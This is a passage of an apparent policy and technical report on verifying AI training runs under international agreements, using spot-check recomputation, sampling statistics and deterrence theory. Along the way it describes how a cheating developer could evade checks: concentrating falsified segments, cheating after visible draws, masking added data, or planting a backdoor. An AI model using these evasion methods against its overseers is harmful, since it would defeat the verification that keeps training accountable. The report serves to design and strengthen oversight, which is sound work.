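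2. The prover may correct its declaration once, within a day. A true correction, such as the right library version, will reproduce the committed state exactly. The verifier then checks whether the corrected training broke a rule.
3. Both sides search for the first wrong step and operation. The prover reveals fingerprints, and then the inputs and output of one operation inside a sealed cluster.
4. The prover makes the suspect chip and its maintenance records available, and both sides repeat the original work on that chip.
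5. The verifier recomputes neighbouring segments and others that used the same chip. Errors that all trace back to that chip would support the prover's explanation, while errors across the cluster would suggest cheating or a software problem.

The investigation stops as soon as one stage explains the mismatch, so most honest errors should not require the prover to reveal much. But it may not always reach the clear finding that Cankaya wants, since some chips fail only once in 100 million repeats. The agreement therefore needs a rule for cases that remain unexplained after the last stage. Counting them against the allowance would let the verifier tolerate a rare fault without repeatedly accepting the same excuse.

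## Why recomputation is slower than training

Most stages of such an investigation involve rerunning training, as does every routine challenge before it. Nguyen and colleagues reran ten 50-step segments from training runs of small models (about 300,000 parameters) on a single H100, and measured each step as taking only 2% to 9% longer than in an ordinary run. A verifier of frontier training will be much slower, mainly because it has far fewer chips than the prover.

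### A hundredth of the chips

A verifier with a tenth of the prover's accelerators would already cost about as much as Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept. At the preferred figure of 1%, the verifier in the example would have 116 chips. If they worked as efficiently as the prover's, they would need 9 days to recompute segment 412, which originally took 2.2 hours. If slower arithmetic and other overheads tripled that time, the recomputation would take 27 days.

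Two formulas describe the verifier's position:

d = s × (g / v) × k

c = v / (g × k)

Here d is the time to rerun one segment and s is the time it originally took. The prover has g chips, the verifier has v, and k is the overhead. The second formula gives c, the share of the run that the verifier can recompute before the run ends. If the verifier has 116 chips and the overhead is threefold, c is 0.33%. In 90 days, the verifier finishes three segments and a third of a fourth.

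| Verifier's chips | Time per segment | Segments rerun in 90 days | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 27 days | 3.3 | 0.33% |
| 348 | 9 days | 10 | 1% |
| 1,160 | 2.7 days | 33 | 3.3% |
| 11,600 | 6.5 hours | 333 | 33% |

Segment length appears only in the first formula, so shorter segments bring results sooner but don't let the verifier check more of the run. If the two sides agreed on segments of 10 steps instead of 100, the 116 chips would finish one every 2.7 days and still cover 0.33% of the run. Checking more would take more chips, a lower overhead or more time. The verifier can keep working after the run ends if the prover has to keep its records, and another 90 days would double the share checked.

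### What can run in parallel

The steps within a segment have to run in order, because each starts from the state the previous one produced. Many chips can share the work within a step, which is how the prover's cluster processes 60 million tokens in 78 seconds. A verifier with as many chips as the prover could recompute a segment in about 6.5 hours. Using more chips to go much faster would be difficult, because each chip would have less to compute between exchanges of data, and dividing the work differently would change the rounding.

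Different segments can run at the same time, since the committed checkpoints supply each segment's starting state. A verifier with 1,160 chips could split them into ten groups and rerun ten segments side by side, or use all the chips on one segment at a time. Both would take 27 days, but running one segment at a time would give the first result after 2.7 days. Splitting the chips makes sense mainly when they are in separate buildings without fast links between them.

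Separate clusters can also split the work of checking a 100-step segment if the prover reruns it and saves a checkpoint every ten steps. Ten clusters can then each check one piece at the same time. Together they do as much work as one cluster would, and the prover's rerun is extra.

### Fitting the model into a small cluster

A more basic problem is that the 116 chips don't have enough memory to hold the training state. The state takes up 14 terabytes, and at 80 gigabytes per chip they have 9.3 terabytes in total.

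Sharding, the usual way to train a model too large for one chip, gives each chip a different part of the state, so it needs enough chips to hold all the parts. In this example, the state alone would fill 175 chips. The gradients, at 4 bytes per weight, bring the total to 18 terabytes, or 225 chips, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. If everything has to stay in the accelerators' own memory, the smallest workable verifier therefore has about 2% of the prover's chips.

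Offloading removes this limit. For most of a step, the chips need only 2 of the 14 bytes per parameter, which hold the weights in the form used for calculation. The other 12 bytes hold the precise copy of the weights and Adam's two averages. The verifier can keep these in the ordinary memory of its 15 or so servers, at about 800 gigabytes per server. The weights and gradients then take up 52 of each chip's 80 gigabytes.

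Offloading often slows training because data has to travel back and forth, but it would add little to a verifier's time when a step takes 116 chips about 6.5 hours. The optimizer uses its state only once per step, so each chip would have to load about 100 gigabytes and send them back once, which takes around 4 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second. The chips should still do the optimizer's arithmetic, even though the servers' ordinary processors would be fast enough, because those processors might not reproduce the chips' results exactly. Adam divides by a square root, and Cankaya found that the fast built-in instructions for square roots and reciprocals on Nvidia chips can differ from the standard result in the last digits.

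If memory is still tight, the chips can throw away intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. This adds a second forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token on top of the usual 6, so each step takes about a third longer.

Links between servers are less of an obstacle for the verifier than for the prover. Suppose the verifier gives each server a consecutive group of layers, and the model passes 25,600 numbers per token from one layer to the next. Each server then sends about 3 terabytes forward and 3 terabytes back per step. Over 6.5 hours, that averages roughly 1 gigabit per second in each direction, which ordinary network equipment can handle. Chips that share a single layer exchange tens of times more data, so they should be in the same server.

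#### Borrowing the prover's chips

The verifier could also run the segment on the prover's own cluster, which has the memory, the links and the original layout. Cankaya describes how to use powerful chips that the verifier does not trust. A small trusted device gives the chips the inputs but not the prover's committed result, then compares their output with that result. Cankaya proposes this for a small audit cluster, but it could extend to the main one.

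A segment would then take 2.2 hours, and ten would use 1% of the run's compute. A separate cluster with 1% of the chips and a threefold overhead could recompute only 3.3 segments in the same 90 days. But the prover's servers may hold the whole archive of checkpoints, including the one that the recomputation is supposed to reproduce. The verifier would have to disconnect that storage or have it wiped. Cankaya estimates that provably overwriting the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and overwriting their solid-state drives takes several hours. Training would also have to stop each time, so the prover would probably prefer to handle several challenges in one interruption.

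### Where a threefold overhead could come from

Srivastava et al. and Arun et al. measured the slowdown from making different types of chip produce identical bits, but only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their reruns mostly took 1.3 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary training. For frontier models, there are only rough indications. DeepSeek describes the overhead of its deterministic kernels as "minimal", while Cankaya estimates that emulation causes at least a tenfold slowdown.

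The verifier falls behind the prover only through work that the prover did not have to do. If the prover trains with deterministic kernels, for example, their slowdown is already part of its 90 days. With the same chips and kernels, the main addition might be the second forward pass, which would bring a segment to 12 days. If the verifier alone also needed arithmetic that was 67% slower, as for Arun and colleagues' billion-parameter model, recomputation would take 2.2 times as long as training. A further 35% for a small cluster that keeps its chips less busy would raise this to three times. The threefold figure is therefore a fairly cautious assumption for a verifier with the right chips, but much too optimistic for one that relies on emulation.

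Loading the checkpoints adds only around 0.1% to a 27-day rerun. Copying them takes 37 minutes, and 15 servers could hash them in about 5 more. Loading time would matter more on a borrowed full-size cluster, where the rerun takes only 2.2 hours.

Calibrating a tolerance can take far longer. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, although the spot check itself took less than 1.5 seconds. Most of that time went into a full reference run that the verifier used to learn what honest training looks like. A full reference run of the example model would take 116 chips about 25 years, even without overhead. A verifier of frontier training therefore has to calibrate on short stretches of training or check that the results match bit for bit.

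Hardware failures can also interrupt a 27-day rerun. At the failure rate that Epoch AI gives for Meta's chips, the verifier's 116 chips would have a failure about every 18 days, so the verifier should save its own recovery checkpoints and keep a spare server. A threefold overhead also triples the chip-hours, so the chance that a silent error in the verifier's hardware corrupts a segment rises from 1.3% to about 4%.

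#### Repeating the work for several parties

One cluster may not be enough for two states that distrust each other's equipment. Cankaya recommends at least three, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same inputs, and no result leaves the facility until their outputs agree. The clusters can work at the same time, so using three needn't cause delay if each party has 116 chips, but it triples the cost.

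If the three parties share only 116 chips, each gets about 39 and a segment takes 81 days. They would finish one segment during the entire run. Even with offloading, 39 chips could not hold the weights and gradients at once, so each party would have to load the model in parts. Cankaya thinks the whole audit environment might fit into three server racks, which is plausible for checking requests to a finished model but very tight for training at this scale.

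Nobody has yet built clusters of this kind for AI verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists infrastructure that still has to be developed, including small clusters that both sides can physically secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that partial re-running was one to five years away.

### How soon a violation comes to light

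A verifier's throughput is the share of training that it ever checks. A verifier can have high throughput and still take a long time to discover a violation, or the reverse.

Suppose the prover uses forbidden data on day 30 of a 90-day training run, and the verifier draws an affected segment the next day. If the verifier's cluster is free, the rerun ends on day 58. The verifier then has to rule out an error of its own before accusing the prover, and a second full rerun would last until day 85. If the cluster was busy with another segment at the time of the draw, the second rerun might not finish until after training ends.

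The verifier can detect many violations sooner if the prover commits to a fingerprint after every step and both sides' computations are bitwise reproducible. It can then compare states after each step and stop at the first difference. If the prover used forbidden data in every step of the segment, the verifier would find a mismatch after the first step, which takes 6.5 hours. Confirming that a segment is clean would still take the full 27 days.

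The verifier could also challenge single steps, each of which would take 6.5 hours to check. In 90 days, it could check 333 steps, which is again 0.33% of the run. But the prover would usually have to rebuild the starting state by rerunning an average of 50 steps from the last stored checkpoint. For 333 challenges, this would occupy the prover's full cluster for 15 days, a much larger burden than the verifier's own work. Single-step challenges are therefore best kept for urgent questions, unless the prover can store far more checkpoints.

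#### Screening every segment

Choi and colleagues developed a less compute-intensive test that a verifier can apply to every segment. Just after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. The verifier measures the model's error on a sample of the declared data at the checkpoints before and after the segment. If the advantage does not jump between the two, the prover probably did not train on those data. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 and the Pythia language models, and was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. Checks of this sort added as little as 1.3% to the compute of a training run.

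In the example, the verifier could test 15 million tokens from each segment, or 0.25% of its data. Running them through both checkpoints would take 116 chips about 22 minutes, a sixth of the time the prover needs to train the segment. The verifier could therefore screen the whole run during training and spend the rest of its time on reruns. The test estimates how much of the declared data the prover left out, so it is less useful for detecting data that the prover secretly added. Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristic and still rely on rerunning some segments for strong guarantees.

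#### Which rules can wait

A slow answer is acceptable if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses a rule that would require developers to test future frontier models for certain risks, such as wider access to weapons of mass destruction, before deploying them on a large scale. An agreement could also delay deployment until the verifier has finished its open challenges. In the example, deployment would wait 27 days after the last draw, or 54 if the verifier had to repeat the segment. Limits on total compute and rules about training data can work the same way, as long as the model stays unused.

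Rules that restrict training itself require faster verification. Under an agreement to slow AI development, a forbidden model could start helping with its developer's research before any public release, perhaps as an intermediate checkpoint. Detecting the violation two months later would not undo that research. The verifier therefore needs signals that arrive within hours, such as missed deadlines for commitments, an implausible amount of declared compute or a failed screening test. It can use these to choose which segment to rerun first, and borrowing the prover's cluster would be worthwhile for that segment.

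### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating attempts at tasks can take more chip time than training on them. But the verifier already has the text of those attempts, and checking it can take much less compute than generating it.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read all the weights from memory. The example's trillion-parameter model has 2 terabytes of weights and runs on 32 H100s, which can together read about 107 terabytes per second. Reading the weights once takes 19 milliseconds, so an attempt of 30,000 tokens takes more than 9 minutes. A verifier with the finished text can process all 30,000 tokens at once, which takes about 5 seconds on the same chips and gives the probability the model assigned to every token. With those probabilities and the recorded random numbers, the verifier can check whether the model would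 have chosen these tokens.

The saving in chip time is smaller, because a developer generates many attempts together and reads the weights once for all of them. With 16 at a time, each attempt uses about 35 seconds of the 32 chips' time, and training on it takes another 14. If the weights have not changed since the model wrote the attempt, training starts with the same forward pass that the verifier needs for its check, so the verifier can redo the update and check the text in about 14 seconds, compared with the prover's 49. Even with a threefold overhead, 116 chips could then cover about 1.2% of this phase instead of 0.33%. The advantage shrinks as the developer generates more attempts at once, and at around 120, writing a token takes no more chip time than checking it.

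These estimates count only reading the weights and the basic arithmetic, and they assume that small rounding differences are acceptable. Cankaya notes that processing a text all at once can round differently from writing it token by token. DiFR, a method Cankaya cites for checking the outputs of finished models, processes the text all at once and uses statistics to allow for the differences. A verifier that needs identical bits may have to repeat the generation token by token with the recorded batch sizes, which loses the saving, unless the prover's software produces the same probabilities either way.

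Attempts written with the same weights don't depend on one another, so the verifier can check them in any order or all at once. Only the updates have to run in sequence. The verifier can therefore sample single attempts instead of whole segments. Checking 3,200 attempts of 30,000 tokens each would take the 116 chips about three and a half hours, including the threefold overhead. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could check 3,200 texts a day by emulation if each text had 6,000 tokens and the model were a smaller one that uses 100 billion parameters per token, so a third country could do this without any accelerators.

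To check an attempt, the verifier needs the exact weights that generated it. If the verifier sampled only attempts generated at the stored checkpoints, the prover would know it could safely falsify the others. So the verifier also has to sample attempts from steps between checkpoints, and the prover has to rebuild the weights for those steps. Sampling many attempts from a few randomly chosen steps reduces the amount of rebuilding.

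Tools can make the original run much slower than the check. An attempt may include an hour of running software or waiting for a website, but the verifier only has to read the recorded response. Rerunning a tool would take as long as it did the first time, and a website may have changed since. While its accelerators recompute the updates, the verifier can use ordinary processors to rerun a sample of the tools that give repeatable results, such as the automatic tests that score a program.

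## How many segments to sample

With 116 chips, the verifier can recompute about 0.33% of the example run before training ends, enough for three full segments out of 1,000. The verifier's chance of catching a cheat with these three segments depends on how much of the run is false and how the prover has spread the false steps.

### The chance that every draw misses

Suppose a share s of the segments is false. A verifier that draws one segment at random gets an honest one with probability 1 − s. If it draws k segments, and recomputing a false segment always exposes it, the prover escapes only when all k are honest:

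P(escape) ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

The formula gives an upper limit because the verifier never draws the same segment twice. Each honest segment it draws leaves fewer honest ones, so the next draw is slightly more likely to hit a false one. If F of the N segments are false, the exact probability is

P(escape) = (N − F)/N × (N − F − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − F − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

If a verifier samples ten of 1,000 segments and 100 of the 1,000 are false, the chance of missing every false segment is 34.7%, just below the limit of 34.9%. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks for the fine-tuning and use of proprietary models, gives a chance of detection of about 65% for the same case.

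To find how many draws a verifier needs for a detection probability p, solve the first formula for k:

k ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − s)

With p = 0.95 and s = 0.1, this gives 28.4, so the verifier needs 29 segments. Smaller violations need many more:

| False segments in 1,000 | Draws for 95% detection, by the formula | Draws for 95% detection, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 29 | 29 |
| 50 | 59 | 57 |
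| 10 | 299 | 258 |
| 1 | 2,995 | 950 |

In the last row, the simple formula gives more segments than the run has, so the exact version is the right one when the sample is a large part of the run.

The number of segments to sample depends on the share that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run. Twenty-nine draws would also be enough for a run of 10,000 segments if a tenth of them were false. Shavit uses the same logarithms to work out how many chips to inspect. If an owner has 100,000 H100s, an inspector needs about 2,980 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of PaLM, but only 60 for a run 50 times larger. If the owner has ten million chips, both numbers are 100 times higher because each run uses a share of the chips that is 100 times smaller.

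At 27 days per segment, checking 29 segments would take the 116 chips more than two years. A verifier with 1,160 chips could finish in 79 days. Sampling more segments also makes false alarms more likely. If 1.3% of an honest prover's segments contain a hardware fault, a sample of 29 will include at least one faulty segment 32% of the time.

### When only one segment is false

If only one segment is false (F = 1), the exact formula for the chance of missing it reduces to 1 − k/N, so the chance of detecting it is k/N, the sampling rate. Sampling three segments detects it 0.3% of the time, and sampling 29 detects it 2.9%.

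Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, plan for roughly the case where only one result is false. Their verifier rechecks a share of the computation equal to the desired confidence, so 50% confidence takes half as much compute as the original work. That is the right amount for this case, but far too much if false results are widespread.

A few segments can contain a lot of training. By Shavit's figures, nine segments of the example run use slightly more compute than all of the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Three randomly sampled segments would have a 2.7% chance of including one of those nine. Planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for behaviour the developer has not declared, might take much less than one segment. Choi and colleagues list backdoors and small amounts of copyrighted text among what their checks can miss.

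Some evidence suggests that very sparse cheating isn't always worthwhile. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies differentially private training, which adds noise to protect the people in the data and so makes the model worse. A trainer could cheat by forging some gradients to steer the model towards a better, non-private one. Forging fewer than 50 steps, at most 1% of any run, brought little or no improvement. But this kind of training caps the influence of each example, which also limits what a forged step can do, and ordinary training need not have such a cap. The attacks also aimed to improve general performance, whereas a backdoor has a much narrower goal.

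Sampling therefore works well for enforcing rules that a prover can break only by falsifying much of the run, such as a ban on training mainly on a certain kind of data, but poorly for rules that a single bad batch could break.

### SciCheck's test of the formula

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with measurements. Their framework, SciCheck, is for scientists who want a colleague to confirm that they trained a model as claimed. The trainer first posts the full plan for the run to a public ledger. The colleague then trains a reference model under the same plan and uses its gradients and weights to fit a statistical model of honest training. A submitted run has to be consistent with this statistical model and pass a spot check of ten randomly drawn segments of 50 steps each.

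The experiments used three kinds of network, each at about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 parameters. One sorted data from particle collisions, one told cats from dogs, and one learned to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. The main experiment had 1,620 submitted runs, a quarter of them honest. The others contained one of three types of misconduct, each at severities of 10%, 30% and 50%:

- Gradient tampering. At every step, the trainer flipped the sign of that share of the gradient's entries.
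- Poisoned data. The trainer gave that share of the examples wrong labels or, for the digits, inverted the pixels.
- Fabrication. The trainer skipped that share of the steps at the end of the run and committed the last real checkpoint again and again. It filled the gap in the statistics with copies from its last real epoch, plus some noise.

The spot check caught every run with tampered gradients or poisoned data. For fabricated runs, the results were close to the formula:

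| Share fabricated | Escapes allowed by the formula | Measured escapes, across the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from the cat-and-dog classifier, where 22 of 45 runs with 10% fabrication passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten sampled segments was fabricated. That is 47% of all 45 runs, while the exact formula gives 30% for this network's 83 segments. A gap this wide would rarely occur by chance in 45 independent runs, though this was the most extreme of nine comparisons.

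The remaining run passed even though the verifier drew a false segment. Training had stopped partway through that segment, and 35 of its 50 steps were real. Its error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65, whereas a fully fabricated segment has an error of 1. The formula assumes that every false segment the verifier draws will fail, which does not hold when the tolerance is loose. The classifier's tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84.

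The statistical comparison added almost nothing to the spot check, which on its own did as well as the full procedure for two of the networks and slightly better for the classifier. A randomly chosen fabricated run looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one at most 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The full procedure rejected 4.4% of the classifier's honest runs and none of the other two networks' honest runs.

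Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, and very little of that went to checking the ten segments. For the particle classifier with 300,000 parameters, retraining took 25 seconds and the whole verification took 52 seconds, of which the ten segments took 0.4 seconds. Checking 29 segments instead would take between 1 and 4 seconds and should catch 95% of the runs in which 10% of segments are fabricated. Checking more segments would have been a much better use of computing time than the statistical model.

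The cheating trainers did not try to build checkpoints that would survive recomputation. No trainer could see which segments were drawn and change its behaviour in response, because the experiments left out the ledger.

### Few long segments or many short ones

The verifier's budget of 0.33% comes to 333 steps. It can spend them on three segments of 100 steps, 33 segments of ten steps or 333 single steps. The chance of detection depends on where the altered steps are, assuming that any altered step makes its segment fail:

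| Altered steps | 3 segments of 100 steps | 33 segments of 10 steps | 333 single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in a row (a tenth of the run) | 27% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000, one in every 100 | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| 100 in a row (one long segment) | 0.3% | 3% | 28% |
| 100, each in a different long segment | 27% | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

If the cheating is concentrated in a tenth of the run, each sampled segment has a one-in-ten chance of landing there, whatever its length. Recomputing another 99 steps next to an altered one adds no information, so sampling more segments is better than sampling longer ones.

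The comparison reverses when the prover alters one step in every 100, because any long segment then contains an altered step and checking just one is certain to catch the prover. A single-step check misses 99% of the time, so 100 of them, which take the same amount of work as one long segment, catch the prover only 63% of the time. With the full budget of 333 steps, the advantage of long segments shrinks to a few percentage points. It disappears if altered steps are rarer than one per long segment.

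Since the prover chooses which steps to alter, the verifier should plan for the arrangement that is least likely to be caught. A prover that wants to alter 1,000 steps and knows that the verifier uses long segments can pack them into ten segments, and three draws will then catch it only 3% of the time. If the verifier checks single steps instead, it will catch the prover at least 96% of the time, however the 1,000 steps are arranged. Short segments are therefore safer when the budget is small.

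Shorter segments don't raise the number of false alarms, because that depends on the total number of steps recomputed. An honest fault is as likely to turn up in 33 segments of ten steps as in 3.3 segments of 100. But with the shorter segments, the prover has to store ten times as many checkpoints or rebuild the missing ones. Longer segments rely more on an exact comparison, since one altered step among 100 can fall within a tolerance more easily than one among ten.

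### Choosing where to look

Uniform sampling gives every segment the same chance of being checked. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a scheme that pays people for training models, with the verifier drawing segments from its own secret. In *SEDULity* (2025), several verifiers each draw their own segments, and one false segment found by any of them is enough to reject the run. If three states each drew ten of the example's 1,000 segments, they would have a 96% chance of catching a prover that had falsified a tenth of all 1,000, and each state would have to trust only its own random numbers.

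Stratified sampling divides the run into blocks and draws from every block. Suppose the verifier makes ten draws, one from each tenth of the run. Cheating that fills one block is always caught. If the same amount of cheating straddles two blocks, the prover escapes at most 25% of the time, compared with 35% under uniform sampling. If it is spread evenly over all ten blocks, the prover escapes 35% of the time under either method. Stratification therefore helps against concentrated cheating and is practically no worse than uniform sampling against other patterns. It does not help with a single false segment, which still escapes 99% of the time.

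A verifier can also check some parts of the run more often than others. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the separate chances of checking each false segment, and the draws are independent, then

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_F)

Ge and colleagues give each step a hidden probability of this kind and make it higher in phases where cheating is worth more. Suppose the verifier in the example can run ten checks on average and reserves half of them for the last 100 segments, because the prover trains on its most valuable data there. Each of these segments then has a 5% chance of being checked, compared with about 0.56% for each of the other 900. If the last phase contained ten false segments, the verifier would catch at least one 40% of the time, up from 10% under uniform sampling, but the chance would fall to 5% if the ten were elsewhere. A prover that can guess the weights will move its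 cheating if it can, so the weights should reflect how much it would gain in each part, and no part should have a weight of zero.

#### Following the largest weight changes

Jia and colleagues select segments by a fixed rule rather than at random, recomputing those with the largest weight changes in each epoch. The quota per epoch works like stratification, since every epoch is checked. They also argue that a forger's errors are easier to detect in large changes.

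Zhao and colleagues object that cheaters can learn what to avoid from any fixed test for suspicious segments. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. If the verifier checks the segments with the largest changes, a prover only has to keep its false segments from being among them.

The size of the weight changes is still useful evidence. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 and secretly added data to one of its 18 training segments. Adding 50% more similar text, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, made the weights move visibly further in that segment than in its neighbours. If a prover adds data to every segment, however, all the changes grow and none stands out. A prover can also hide the added data by leaving out some declared data to make room for it, or by briefly using a lower learning rate than it declared.

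Choi and colleagues therefore recompute the segments that look suspicious and add some random ones. The random draws catch cheating that is spread over the whole run, and the verifier can use them to judge how large an honest change should be. A verifier that can recompute 33 segments might pick eight that look suspicious and draw the other 25 at random. The random draws would still catch cheating in a tenth of the run 93% of the time, compared with 97% if all 33 were random. That reduction seems worth accepting for a chance to catch a crude violation in a single segment, which random draws would almost certainly miss.

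### Draws that the prover sees during the run

All these probabilities hold only if the prover cannot learn the draws before committing to the whole run. If it commits in stages and sees a fixed number of draws along the way, it can wait until the last draw and then cheat without being caught.

If a verifier draws exactly three of the 1,000 segments, and the prover knows this and sees each draw during the run, the prover can cheat safely after the third draw. On average, that draw falls three quarters of the way through the run. A prover that wants to falsify the last tenth can do so safely 73% of the time, and it avoids being caught by not cheating the rest of the time. If the draws were hidden, the verifier would catch the same cheating 27% of the time.

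Stratified draws have the same weakness within each block. Once the verifier announces which segments it has drawn from a block, the prover can cheat on the block's other segments without being caught, so the prover must commit to the entire block before the announcement.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest independent draws, which remove this advantage. If the verifier checks every new segment with the same probability q = 0.33%, however many it has already checked, falsifying segment 999 is as risky as falsifying segment 1. If the prover falsifies 100 segments, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 0.0033)¹⁰⁰, or 28%, wherever those segments are.

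Liu and Sharma apply this rule to single steps. At the 1% replay rate they used to measure overhead, a trainer would have to falsify 299 steps before the chance of detection reached 95%.

Independent draws make the verifier's workload unpredictable. With 1,000 segments and q = 0.33%, it would check 3.3 segments on average, with a 4% chance of checking none and a 5% chance of checking seven or more. Recomputing seven segments would take 116 chips 190 days. If its cluster is busy when a segment is drawn, the verifier should still announce the draw, have the prover keep that segment's checkpoints and data, and recompute the segment when the chips are free. If it skipped the draw instead, a prover that knew about the backlog could cheat safely until the backlog cleared.

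The verifier could instead sample a fixed number of segments and hide which ones it chose until the run ends. It would then know its workload in advance, but it could not begin recomputing until training was finished.

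## Keeping the threat credible on every step

At a sampling rate of 0.33%, or about one segment in 300, a prover that falsifies a single segment will almost certainly go undetected. Sampling can still deter cheating, but only if the prover would lose far more if caught than it could gain.

### When cheating does not pay

Let p be the probability that the verifier detects a violation, g the prover's gain if the violation goes undetected, and L its loss if the verifier catches it. Cheating does not pay when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

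pL > (1 − p)g

This is the same as p > g/(g + L). At p = 1/300, the loss must exceed 299 times the gain. Larger violations are easier to detect, so a smaller penalty relative to the gain is enough to deter them. If the verifier draws each segment independently at one in 300, the loss has to exceed these values:

| False segments | Chance of detection | Loss needed, as a multiple of the total gain | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain from one segment |
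|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 29 | 295 |
| 100 | 28% | 2.5 | 252 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.04 | 37 |

The last column assumes that every false segment brings the same gain. In that case, a penalty that deters one also deters any larger number. But *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the example of a series of nuclear material thefts in which the most valuable theft is the one that completes a bomb. A hundred segments of forbidden training could likewise be worth much more than a hundred times the value of one if together they give the model a new capability.

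Here p has to be the probability that a violation is both detected and punished. If the other parties would punish only half of the violations they detected, the loss would have to exceed 599 times the gain. But recomputation need not be the only means of detection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) recommends combining imperfect tools, including intelligence operations, so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. If intelligence had an independent 10% chance of exposing a violation, and every detected violation were punished, p would rise to 10.3% and the required loss would fall to about nine times the gain.

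### Covert adversaries and their limits

A prover that weighs these odds is a covert adversary, a term from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Earlier work in cryptography mostly assumed either semi-honest parties, who follow the rules but try to learn secrets, or malicious ones, who may do anything. Aumann and Lindell had in mind businesses, politicians and diplomats, who often cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught.

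The deterrence factor, ε, is the minimum probability that the other parties will detect cheating. In a basic two-party protocol, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, so ε = 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. For a single false segment in the example run, ε is only 1/300.

The definition allows some cheating to succeed so that the checks need much less computation. It also requires that the protocol never accuse an honest party. Recomputation alone cannot guarantee this, because a faulty chip can cause the same mismatch as a false record.

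A very large gain can defeat this kind of deterrence. Suppose a state believes that one forbidden training run would give it a decisive military advantage, worth as much to it as the heaviest penalty it could suffer. Then g = L, and the verifier needs a 50% chance of detection. If the state can hide the violation in one segment, the verifier has to recompute half the run. With a threefold overhead, doing that during training would take 17,400 chips, 1.5 times as many as the prover has. The advantage could also reduce L, because a state with a decisive lead may be able to ignore sanctions.

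It is still unclear how much secret training would bring such an advantage. Cankaya asks whether defeating a slowdown would require several covert training runs, and how large they would have to be. Negotiators need at least a rough answer to estimate g and judge whether a sampling rate of one in 300 is enough.

Deterrence also weakens if a prover doubts that it would be punished. If 1.3% of an honest prover's segments contain a hardware fault, about 4% of honest runs would produce a mismatch at this sampling rate. The other parties would be reluctant to impose a penalty of 299 times the gain before ruling out a fault. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) studies a similar problem in cyberwarfare, where a defender cannot be sure who attacked and retaliating against an innocent party is harmful. In its model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive,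 all the others do too. Those attackers can avoid blame because another attacker might be responsible, much as a prover could blame a mismatch on faulty chips.

### Protecting the weakest step

A good average sampling rate is not enough if the prover can choose where to cheat. For a segment with sampling rate qᵢ and gain gᵢ, the condition is

qᵢ > gᵢ/(gᵢ + L)

and it must hold for every segment separately. If the verifier checks 999 segments at one in 300 but can never check the last one, the average hardly changes, yet the prover can falsify the last segment without any risk. The same applies to single steps within a segment. An altered step that the comparison cannot detect is safe to falsify even if the verifier draws its segment.

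The prover may also choose the most valuable segment instead of the least protected one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 segments are worth ten times as much to falsify as the other 900. If the verifier checks every segment with a probability of one in 300, the loss has to exceed 2,990 times the gain from an ordinary segment. If the verifier instead checks each valuable segment with probability 1.64% and each ordinary one with probability 0.17%, a loss of about 600 times that gain is enough. This takes slightly fewer checks on average, 3.1 instead of 3.3.

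An agency that inspects several states has to divide its effort in a similar way. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) applies game theory to this problem, mainly for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to find the conditions under which inspections deter violations.

Uniform sampling would be enough if the penalty were always proportional to the gain, because g/(g + L) would then be the same for every segment. In a related result for a series of inspections, Von Stengel proves that the inspector can ignore the number and value of the violations the other side still plans only if the penalty is a fixed multiple of each violation's reward. States cannot raise penalties without limit, so the most valuable segments need extra checks.

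#### What makes a step safe to falsify

A prover could look for six weaknesses, each of which the agreement can remove with a rule:

| Weakness | Rule |
|---|---|
| The prover can predict the draw. | The draw uses randomness that does not exist until the prover has committed. |
| The verifier has used up its audit budget. | Every segment keeps its chance of selection, however many the verifier has already checked. |
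| The prover has deleted the saved states. | The prover keeps them until the retention period ends, and a missing state counts as a false one. |
| The segment is too large for the verifier's machines. | The hard limits stay within what the verifier has shown it can recompute. |
| The verifier cannot run the prover's software. | The prover uses only chips, libraries and kernels that the verifier has tested, and gets approval before changing them. |
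| The prover can refuse a challenge cheaply. | A refusal or late answer costs as much as a proven violation. |

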